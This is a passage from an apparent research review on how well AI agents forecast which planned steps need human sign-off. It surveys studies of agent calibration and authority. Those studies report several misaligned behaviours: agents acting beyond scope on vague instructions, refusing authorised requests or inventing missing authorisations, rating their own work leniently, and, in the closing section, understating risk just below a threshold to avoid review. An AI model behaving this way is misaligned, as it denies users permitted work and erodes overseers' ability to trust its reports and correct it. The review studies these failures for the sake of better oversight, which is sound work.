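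Pochampally also found that the format of the question affected how often models chose to act. Across five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by 52.5 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. If probability estimates are similarly sensitive to format, a company that rewords its planning prompt may have to check calibration again.

All ten models asked the user less often when they had to do the job with tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but only 4.2% of its runs with tools ended in a question to the user. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, a model working with tools had to come up with the action itself. A sign-off forecast is also a judgement about an action described in advance, so an agent may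 flag a step and then not ask when it reaches that step. This is another reason for the harness to enforce the flags.

Models did far better when a written policy determined the answer. Pochampally gave three models explicit rules about when to ask, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. This suggests that it is much easier to forecast whether a rule requires sign-off than whether a person would want to be asked, at least if the agent has the rule and the relevant facts.

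Judging a single action may also require information that doesn't exist when the agent writes its plan. *Safety Sentry* (2026) sorts individual steps into execute, ask and refuse. Its labelling instructions allow a step to go ahead if earlier searches have settled which object it applies to. While planning, the agent has to guess whether those searches will succeed.

Classifiers miss some actions that need permission, even when given the exact action. Claude Code's automatic mode uses a classifier as a run-time gate. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this classifier let through 17% of 52 actions that went too far, or about nine actions, which is too few for a precise rate.

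### When the agent knows who has authority

Agents make some wrong decisions because they lack information about who may do what. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined four related open-source systems for running agents. They found that none gave the model a list of what the user was allowed to do, and that the model could not reliably tell the user's instructions from those inside a document it had read.

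SudoBench measures how much this information helps. Like DeputyBench, it uses pairs of tasks that differ in one fact. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to someone. The agent should send the list if the system has verified that a colleague wrote the memo, but not if an unverified outsider wrote it. In other pairs, the list of permitted actions changes instead. The benchmark has 135 pairs, and a model passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right.

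Siu and colleagues tested ten models with and without two kinds of context: a label showing who wrote each document and a list of permitted actions.

| Context supplied | Both versions right | Acted in both | Acted in neither | Acted only when forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
| Author label | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% |
| List of permitted actions | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% | 1.6% |
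| Both | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |

Without context, the two versions look identical to the model, so the 5.8% comes from chance variation in its answers. With both kinds of context, the models held back in 86% of the forbidden cases, up from 40%, but they still failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests, about the same as before.

The ten models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 and three others held back in at least 98% of forbidden cases but completed only 33% to 61% of the authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but held back in only 32% of forbidden cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, getting 64.4% of pairs right.

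Siu and colleagues examined 500 failures on authorised requests. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, without mentioning whether the user had permission. In another 12%, it claimed that an authorisation was missing when the system had not indicated this. Such misreadings became more common when the models had both kinds of context. If agents forecast in the same way, they will give steps that involve sensitive material a high probability of needing sign-off, even when the user already has authority over them.

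These scores are much lower than the near-perfect ones with explicit rules in DelegationBench, but the tests are not equally hard. A model that is right in 86% of forbidden cases and 63% of authorised ones would get both right in about 54% of pairs if the errors were independent. SudoBench also requires the model to carry out the action, and 15% of the failures on authorised requests with full context happened because the model reached the five-turn limit.

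SudoBench also has no separate category for asking permission, so a model that stops to ask passes the forbidden version and fails the authorised one. The benchmark doesn't cover whether someone else could approve a forbidden request. It tests whether an agent can recognise existing authority, which is only part of forecasting whether a step will need a new sign-off.

The list of permitted actions is available before the work starts, so the harness could compare it with the plan and spot steps that the user has no authority to request. Author labels are less useful during planning because the agent may not yet have opened the documents. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) evaluates a design in which a classifier predicts from the task description which permissions the agent will need. The system grants a predicted permission only if the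 limits on the user's role and the organisation's list of forbidden combinations also allow it, so an overly broad prediction can't give the agent more than those fixed rules permit.

### Acting on vague instructions

Users often don't specify exactly what they want. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, using 69 tasks in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the intended action, how precisely it identified the target, and how far a mistake could spread, but they kept the correct action the same.

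The study tested five combinations of models and agent software. In runs where the agents acted, they crossed a boundary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination, either by changing the wrong thing or by doing more than the task required. Across all runs, including those in which the agents did nothing, the rate was 27.0% to 46.3%.

Agents did worst when the target was vague. Among runs in which they acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the instruction named the target exactly, but only 8.6% were when it used a phrase like "the old one" that matched several candidates. In the ambiguous cases, the agents usually picked a plausible candidate and went ahead.

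Agents acted about as often when a mistake could spread through a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They asked more questions as the target became vaguer, perhaps because a question like "which branch do you mean?" is easy to formulate. When agents are warned that a system is live, they have no missing fact to ask about, but the warning may be why a manager would want to approve the step.

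How often agents asked questions depended on both the model and the software around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs with one agent program and 44.5% with another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's software but 10.5% with OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's software makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. A model that rarely asks may therefore still have noticed the ambiguity.

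The study measures how agents behave, not how well they forecast which actions need sign-off. Crossing a boundary is different from skipping a necessary sign-off. An agent that deletes the wrong branch may only have lacked information about which one to delete, and deleting the right branch may still have required approval. Ji and colleagues also turned off the usual confirmation prompts, so the rates don't show how often a reviewer would miss such mistakes. Most of the models were small.

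Still, two of the results are useful for forecasting. An agent can often detect a vague target while planning by listing the branches and checking how many fit the description. The type of system also matters. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 59.8% of runs involving live deployments and network traffic and 77.2% of those involving shared infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% for the other seven types of task. A rule that flags every change to a shared live system might therefore be a strong baseline to compare an agent's forecasts against.

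### Forecasts for a known reviewer

All these tests have a single correct answer for everyone, but need by preference depends on the reviewer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict individual people's decisions. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with which tools. For each item, participants could choose to always share it, share it but be asked next time, withhold it but be asked next time, or never share it.

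The predictor combined a language model with a method that suggested decisions based on what people with similar answers had chosen. The model received these suggestions, the person's earlier decisions, and a description of the person that included their age range and attitude to privacy. The system made predictions only for questions it had not seen that person answer.

| Past requests available for each person | Accuracy |
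|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% |

The 66.9% accuracy is lower than the 69.3% that a program would have achieved by always predicting "share", since people chose to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions used. The predictor was still more informative, because it correctly predicted about 69% of the refusals and the program would have predicted none. But a description of a person is clearly much less useful for prediction than a few of their past decisions.

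A company could therefore start with a forecast based on other reviewers and adjust it as it learns about a particular one. This might not take long, since one to four past requests raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points. The company could also rely on the prediction only when its confidence is high. Wu and colleagues' predictor was right 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of decisions where its confidence was highest, but the person would still have to make the other three-quarters.

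Some people are much harder to predict than others. The system predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of participants, but its accuracy averaged only 69.7% for the fifth of participants it predicted worst. For one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused to share in others, accuracy was 49%. A company that looks only at average accuracy could miss a reviewer whose decisions the agent predicts poorly, so it should check accuracy separately for each reviewer once it has enough data.

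The bigger difference between this study and sign-off forecasting is that Wu and colleagues scored only the "always" and "never" answers. On average, participants gave those answers to about 45% of requests for data the task really needed, and for the other 55% they wanted the assistant to ask again next time. These unscored requests are the ones that needed sign-off by preference. Wu and colleagues therefore tested predictions of which permanent answer people will choose, while a sign-off forecast has to predict whether people want to be asked at all.

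People's decisions can also be mistaken. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system trained on those decisions would learn to predict the mistakes too.

### Comparing a marked plan with the run

There seems to be no published study in which agents mark the steps of a plan that will need approval and researchers then compare those marks with what happened in the run. *Waypoint* comes close to the first part, the marking of steps. Felder and colleagues recorded 137 occasions on which developers intervened in a plan, 83 with *Waypoint* and 54 with the ordinary plan mode. These records show where developers intervened during planning, but not whether the steps they ignored later needed approval.

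*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent that works under a security policy that labels all data as trusted or untrusted. If the agent has read untrusted text, such as an email from outside, the policy may require a person to approve its later actions, in case the text contains hidden instructions. Prudentia's model receives the policy for each tool, so it can predict which actions will need approval and look for a plan that needs fewer approvals.

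Suppose an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential action. If the agent reads the email, it may need ten approvals. If it instead asks the user to vouch for the email before reading it, it can do all ten jobs without another approval. Before Prudentia opens untrusted data, it has to explain why it needs the data and list the actions it intends to take afterwards.

Kolluri and colleagues measure the total number of approvals needed across all successfully completed tasks, and the share of tasks the agent completes with no more than a given number of approvals. If an agent completes three tasks with 0, 1 and 4 approvals, the total is 5, and it has completed one-third of the tasks with no approvals and two-thirds with at most one. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced the total by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier agent under the same kind of policy, and completed up to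 9% more tasks with no approvals.

The results suggest that agents can use advance knowledge of approval rules to plan better. The measures count approvals rather than correct forecasts, so they don't show how accurate the agent's predictions were. A plan might need fewer approvals because the agent predicted well or because it generally avoids untrusted data. Kolluri and colleagues also point out that the policy's labels for tool results aren't available to the agent in advance.

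However, the experiment already has most of what a test of forecasts would need. The policy automatically determines which actions require approval, so nobody has to label them by hand. Researchers could have the agent estimate the probability that each action it lists will require approval, store those estimates before it opens the data, and compare them with the approvals the policy then requires. This would test how well the agent predicts what the policy requires, but testing how well it predicts what people want to be asked about would require real reviewers and a way for them to say when they wanted to be asked.

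## How well agents predict their own failures

A step that no rule covers may still need human sign-off if the agent is likely to get it wrong, as with step 2 of the refund plan. An agent's estimate of how likely it is to fail is therefore evidence of need by benefit.

An agent's estimate of whether a step will succeed can't replace a forecast of whether the step will need sign-off. An agent can be 99% sure that it will send the right refunds to the right customers, and company policy may still require a signature. And a failed search of the billing records doesn't need human attention if the agent can simply search again.

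Researchers have studied these estimates much more than sign-off forecasts, mostly on programming tasks, where automatic tests show whether the work succeeded.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. They also asked each model to estimate the probability that an agent built on it would succeed. Before execution, the estimating agent could read the task and the code but could not run or change anything, much like an agent that is still planning. After execution, it saw the finished patch, and in one variant it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

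| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average predicted chance of success was too high. Of the predictions for tasks that failed, 62% had put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of the predictions for tasks that succeeded had put it below 30%.

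The models were also poor at predicting which tasks they would solve. The next table gives AUROC, with 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| Model | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

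For all three models, estimates made before execution ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary estimates made afterwards, despite using less information. None of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch raises a model's estimate and leads it to give less weight to the task's difficulty. On one task, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the exact name of a browser setting was uncertain. After seeing a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

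The agents became less confident of success as they worked. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, the average estimate dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5, below Claude's actual success rate of 27%. Good forecasts should not drift like this. The drop also barely distinguished successful runs from failed ones, since average confidence in the two stayed within five points throughout. A reviewer who stepped in whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted good and bad runs about equally often. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

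Looking for bugs reduced all three models' overconfidence, at about twice the cost per task ($0.52 instead of $0.23). It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, so the model became more pessimistic but no better at telling the two apart. Gemini lowered its estimates by 5 points on successful tasks and 18 on failed ones, and Claude by 8 and 16. The larger drops on failed tasks would be a real improvement, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance. An agent could also search its plan for flaws, though this study tested the method only on finished patches.

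Asking several models for a forecast may not help much. In 87% of cases, three models all made the same prediction before execution about whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Whether agents learn from failing

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether experience corrects this overconfidence. The researchers first asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

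They then offered each model nine contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model could see its earlier results and could decline any contract. Half the contracts were within its ability, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

Every model still predicted a success rate above 50% after repeated failures. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 nevertheless earned much more, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts, which was roughly the right share. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned about nothing.

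Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates. Cut-offs in each model's stated probability predicted nearly all of its choices, and those choices were consistent with maximizing expected utility. The models accepted bad contracts because their estimates were too high.

If agents also based their sign-off requests on their probability estimates, correcting the estimates would also correct when they ask. But the models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, described earlier, often answered despite low confidence and a penalty for errors. In the contract experiment, each model gave its probability and its decision in the same reply, which may have made the two agree.

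In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and gave a new estimate after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better at the end than after the first call, and models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so the reason for the difference in confidence is unclear. A company would have to measure its own agent to know whether its confidence rises or falls during a task.

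### Newer models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. The models worked in a terminal on tasks such as configuring a system or processing data. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, and the researchers compared this with its success rate over up to 32 attempts. The excess in the table is the average prediction minus the actual rate, in percentage points.

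| Model | TBLite: success | TBLite: excess | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success | Terminal-Bench 2.1: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

All three models lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but still overestimated how often they would succeed. The same prediction can also be much less accurate from one model than from another. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

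GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 on TBLite, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. But forecasting its average success rate for every task would have scored 0.728 × 0.272 = 0.20. Taken at face value, its separate forecasts for each task were slightly less accurate than that constant forecast.

These models couldn't inspect the environment before forecasting, but a planning agent usually can. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents predicted their scores more accurately when they had more information about the task, while extra reasoning made almost no difference. This is a reason to let an agent read before it forecasts, if the reading is permitted.

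A more capable model, tested on much harder problems, was much more overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Of the 87 that turned out to be clearly stated and still open, it settled nine (10.3%), compared with its average forecast of 61.7%.

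The model's forecasts still helped distinguish the conjectures it settled from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the AUROC is imprecise. Selecting problems for their high forecasts probably also widened the gap between forecasts and results, since this tends to pick problems whose chances the model has overestimated.

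Some recent models are better calibrated on easier questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) looked at answers that models had rated at least 90% likely to be right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find, while GPT-5.6 Sol rated its answers about 98% likely to be right and about 82% of them were. The models were rating answers they had already given, which may be easier than predicting the result of work they haven't started.

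### Training agents on outcomes

Developers can train an agent to make better predictions by rewarding it according to what happened. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. With every action, the agent stated its confidence, c, that the whole attempt would succeed. It tried each training task six times. If Y is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, each statement of confidence earned

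reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

This is one minus the Brier penalty. The agent also earned rewards for completing the task and for stating its confidence in the right format, and another term controlled the spread of its estimates.

Step 0, the agent's first action, is the closest point to plan time because the environment has not yet responded. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, training raised AUROC at step 0 from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, depending on the reward version. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to 0.12 or less, but Hathidara attributes much of that fall to the agent learning that it usually fails.

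Results for later steps can be misleading, because failed attempts in ALFWorld run longer and most late steps therefore belong to failures. A baseline that gives early steps a high score and late steps a low one, without looking at what the agent does, had an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps of the untrained agent's runs, compared with 0.74 for the agent's own confidence. It also matched or beat every trained version. Over the first three steps it was no better than chance, so position cannot explain the improvement at step 0. Evaluators of sign-off forecasts also need to compare them with a position-only baseline, because payments and emails may often come late in a plan.

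The trained agent became better at telling which tasks it would fail, but in ALFWorld it did not become better at telling which attempts at the same task would fail. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, it did become somewhat better at this early in an attempt.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single AUROC can easily hide whether a predictor identifies failing attempts or only difficult tasks. In its example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure, and every attempt at the second 90%, has an AUROC of 0.90, even though its scores don't distinguish failures from successes within either task. On real collections of runs, monitors meant to detect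 failing attempts early had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task.

Knowing which tasks are hard is useful while the agent is still planning. But sign-off forecasts have a similar weakness. If payments usually need sign-off and searches don't, an agent can get a high AUROC just by recognising payments. The company has to compute AUROC for payments alone to find out whether the agent can tell which ones need sign-off.

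### A threshold for handing over

An agent that knows its chance of success still has to decide when that chance is too low to continue without help. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives a rule for this decision, Bayesian self-escalation. The rule is designed for a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one, but the helper could also be a person.

Let b be the probability that the agent will get the task right, and q the probability that the helper will. A wrong result costs L, handing over costs γ, and each of the agent's remaining T − t steps costs κ. The expected costs are

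Carrying on = (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L

Handing over = γ + (1 − q)L

The second is lower when

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

An agent should hand over more readily when the reviewer is reliable, errors are expensive, or review is cheap. Suppose a reviewer gets 95% of cases right, a wrong refund costs $200, the reviewer's time costs $10, and the agent has five steps left at 40 cents each, or $2 in total. The agent should then hand over if it estimates its chance of success at less than 0.95 − 10/200 + 2/200 = 0.91.

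The rule works only if b is accurate. Suppose the agent's actual chance of success is 0.60 but it believes 0.95. It carries on, at an expected cost of $2 + 0.40 × $200 = $82. Handing over would have cost $10 + 0.05 × $200 = $20. Shaikh proves that, at this threshold, the average loss from inaccurate estimates is at most L times the average distance between the agent's estimate and the best estimate available from the same evidence. Here the limit is $200 × 0.35 = $70, and the loss is $82 − $20 = $62.

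An agent's mistakes do the most damage when it is confident in them. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases in a simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also handed over only 37% of cases instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

The formula also leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence. In the simulation, the agent handed over 68% of cases and reached 93.4% accuracy with this formula. With a more elaborate version that includes what the agent may learn by continuing, it handed over 40% and reached 96.0%.

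Shaikh also tested a simplified version with a fixed threshold on 257 programming problems. It estimated success from statistics of the small model's output, such as the model's uncertainty about each word, rather than by asking the model. The AUROC of this estimate was 0.51 near the start of an answer and 0.76 at the end. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern in long tasks, where confidence predicted failure weakly until shortly before the end. A forecast made at plan time can't use this late evidence, but it can use other information, such as the files the agent has read.

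Handing over a problem doesn't always solve it. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 problems that the small model failed. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't know which contract applies can't correct the refund calculation, even if the agent is very likely to get it wrong. The rule also doesn't account for consent, which policy may require no matter how high b is.

### What recalibration can repair

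Recalibration uses past results to correct an agent's stated probabilities. For example, if steps that an agent rates at 90% succeed only 70% of the time, the harness can replace 90% with 70%. This corrects consistent overconfidence, but it doesn't improve the agent's ability to rank steps by how likely they are to succeed.

Suppose agents A and B each forecast 100 steps, giving half of them a 90% chance of success and the other half 50%. Each agent succeeds on 50 steps.

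| Agent | Stated chance of success | Steps | Succeeded | Recalibrated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| A | 50% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| B | 90% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Both agents are overconfident by 20 points on average. Subtracting 20 points makes A's forecasts match the observed rates and improves its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. The outcome is equally likely whether B's forecast is high or low, so recalibration turns all of B's forecasts into 50%. This improves B's Brier score from 0.33 to 0.25, the same score as a constant 50% forecast.

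Suppose a reviewer has time to check 50 steps. If she checks the ones A rates lowest, she sees 35 of its 50 failures. With B she sees 25, no more than she would by picking steps at random. Recalibration changes neither number because it doesn't improve the ranking of the steps. A's AUROC is 0.70 before and after, and B's is 0.50.

GPT-5.2-Codex was closer to B. Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling, a standard method, cut the calibration error of the ordinary estimates it made after finishing the work to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the estimates it made after looking for bugs. But those ordinary estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58. Gemini's estimates before execution averaged 99%, so they varied too little between tasks for any correction to help much. The agents in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) were more like A, with confidence scores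 that were too high to use as probabilities but still useful for ranking.

A correction for overconfidence also has to be based on data from the same model doing similar work. Subtracting 13 points, which corrects GLM-5.2 on TBLite, would leave Qwen3.5-9B 25 points too confident. To improve the ranking itself, an agent needs better information or better training, such as Hathidara's.

### From whole tasks to single steps

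Nearly all of these studies test forecasts of whole-task success. Even Hathidara's agent, which gives a number at every step, predicts the result of the whole attempt. Such a forecast doesn't show which steps a person should review. A ten-step plan with a 74% chance of success might have ten steps that each succeed 97% of the time (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74), with no obvious step to review. Or it might have nine steps that are certain to succeed and one with a 74% chance, which would be the obvious one to review.

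*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing predictions about individual steps. Before controlling a simulated household robot, eight models predicted which of a task's requirements they would meet, but they gave one confidence rating for the whole list rather than one for each requirement. Overconfidence was widespread. The models predicted the final result more accurately as they worked, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed, and failed to notice when something they had already achieved was undone.

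Establishing which step caused a failure is also hard. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models to mark the first mistake in failed programming runs. Models from different developers agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases. The researchers then restarted the agent from different points in each run to measure its chance of success from there. That chance did not drop at 66% of the marked steps.

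A problem may therefore begin before the marked step, where it first becomes visible. If the refund agent misread the contracts at step 2, the first obvious sign might be a wrong payment at step 4. An agent trained on labels that mark step 4 as the failure would learn to ask for help after the list of customers was already wrong.

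## Whether agents understate risk to avoid interruptions

A company has to know why a forecast is too low before it can fix the problem. In the refund plan, step 2 got a forecast of 0.10 although two contracts conflicted. If the agent had read both contracts before it wrote the plan, missing information couldn't explain the low forecast, and four other explanations would remain.

The agent may not recognise the risk because it has never learned that choosing between conflicting contracts requires someone with authority. It may know this rule but not see that it applies to these two contracts. It may judge the step too leniently because it wrote the plan itself. Or training may have taught it that low forecasts are rewarded, since a plan with fewer flagged steps is delayed less often.

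To tell these apart, the company can question the agent in four ways. It can ask whether choosing between conflicting contracts generally needs approval. It can show the plan and the contracts to a fresh copy of the agent, as if someone else had written the plan. It can ask the agent for a forecast just after the agent writes the plan, with nothing depending on the answer. Or it can ask for that forecast at the same point, but with a high answer stopping the work.

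| Explanation | General question | Fresh copy | Own plan, no consequences | Own plan, high answer stops work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not recognise the risk | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Fails to apply what it knows | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Judges its own plan leniently | High | High | Low | Low |
| Has learned that low forecasts pay | High | High | High | Low |

Real agents may fit more than one row. An agent that has learned to give low forecasts may give them out of habit, even when the forecasts have no consequences. It would then look like an agent that fails to apply its knowledge. Developers could detect this habit by comparing the agent before and after training.

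A low risk forecast alone is weak evidence that an agent is avoiding interruptions. The agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study overestimated their chances of success even though no one was going to stop them for giving a low estimate.

### Knowing a risk and applying the knowledge

Agents usually know about obvious dangers. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 328 situations in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking whether they mattered, and tested nine models, all now old, on each one. The models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time from a short abstract description, and 78% of the time on average from the full record of the run. When they had to continue the run from just before the risky action, they acted safely in only 13% of cases.

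A sign-off forecast is most like the test with the full record, because the agent has to find the risk in a particular case. The drop from 98% to 78% on the same situations suggests that the models had the knowledge but didn't always apply it. But the abstract descriptions made the task easier by naming the flaw. One described an agent deleting files without checking whether they were important, whereas a plan might just include the step "free up disk space". Every situation was also risky, so a model that always answered yes would have passed both reading tests.

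The gap between recognising a risk and acting safely was no smaller in more capable models. The scores for acting safely were low partly because Tang and colleagues chose only situations in which agents had already gone wrong.

Agents may also go ahead without considering whether they should act. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues gave agents 200 coding tasks in which the reported bug no longer existed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Five recent models, run in four harnesses, proposed undesirable changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the bug first helped, but they then left some partly fixed bugs unrepaired.

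Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias, and found that instructions have to present doing nothing as a way to succeed. The benchmark doesn't ask agents about risk, so it can't show whether they understate it. It does show that an agent may fail to stop simply because it assumes it should be changing something. Such an agent would give a low probability of needing sign-off to edits that a reviewer would reject as pointless.

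### Leniency towards their own work

The simplest way to get sign-off forecasts is to have the agent write them in the same reply as the plan. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, give a reason to avoid this. They had ten models rate the correctness or risk of actions, such as code changes. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared as the model's own work, either in the same reply as the rating or in the previous one.

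For code correctness, the researchers could check the ratings against software tests. Baseline ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous reply, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply, mainly because the models rated incorrect patches more generously. The drop between conditions is more useful than the 0.99 baseline, which may not carry over to other tasks, since Kaddour and colleagues' agents were barely better than chance at judging their own finished patches.

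In a simulated company mailbox, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference if the code still appeared in the user's message, and longer reasoning did not consistently help.

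A fresh copy of the agent may escape this bias because it receives the plan as a document to assess, as in the baseline. The copy also needs the files the planning agent read, or it will judge the plan less leniently but with less information. In the refund example, it would need the contracts as well as the six-line plan.

Khullar and colleagues tested ratings of actions that models had already written or taken. An agent may be less committed to a step it has only proposed, so the bias could be weaker in plans. A company can check this by having the planning agent and a fresh copy of it make forecasts for the same plans, then comparing the results. It should use plans the agent wrote itself, because the bias was much weaker, and often absent, when models rated other models' work.

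### The incentive to report just under the threshold

An agent with accurate beliefs may still have a reason to state a lower number. Suppose developers train it to minimise a loss. The agent reports q, and y is 1 if the step needs sign-off and 0 otherwise. The loss has two parts:

- w(q − y)², where w is the weight on accuracy
- c, the cost of an interruption, charged whenever q is at or above the threshold t

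The cost c could be a deliberate penalty or a side effect, as when the agent runs out of time waiting for a reviewer and loses the reward for finishing. A junior doctor may hesitate to call a senior colleague for a similar reason.

If the agent believes the probability is p, its expected loss is

w(p − q)² + wp(1 − p), plus c if q ≥ t

If p is below t, the honest report is best. If p is at or above t, honesty costs c + wp(1 − p), while reporting just under t costs about w(p − t)² + wp(1 − p). Understating is therefore better when

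w(p − t)² < c, or p < t + √(c/w)

With w = 1, c = 0.04 and t = 0.3, the square root is 0.2, so the agent gains by understating any probability from 0.3 up to 0.5. At p = 0.40, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.28, while a report of 0.29 has an expected loss of about 0.25. At p = 0.60, the expected loss from an honest report is still 0.28, but a report of 0.29 raises it to about 0.34.

Such an agent would still flag the refunds (0.95) and the emails (0.60), but it would hide the doubtful steps, such as correcting the customer records (0.30). The range of probabilities it understates would grow as accuracy counts for less. With w = 0.05, it would understate every probability above 0.3.

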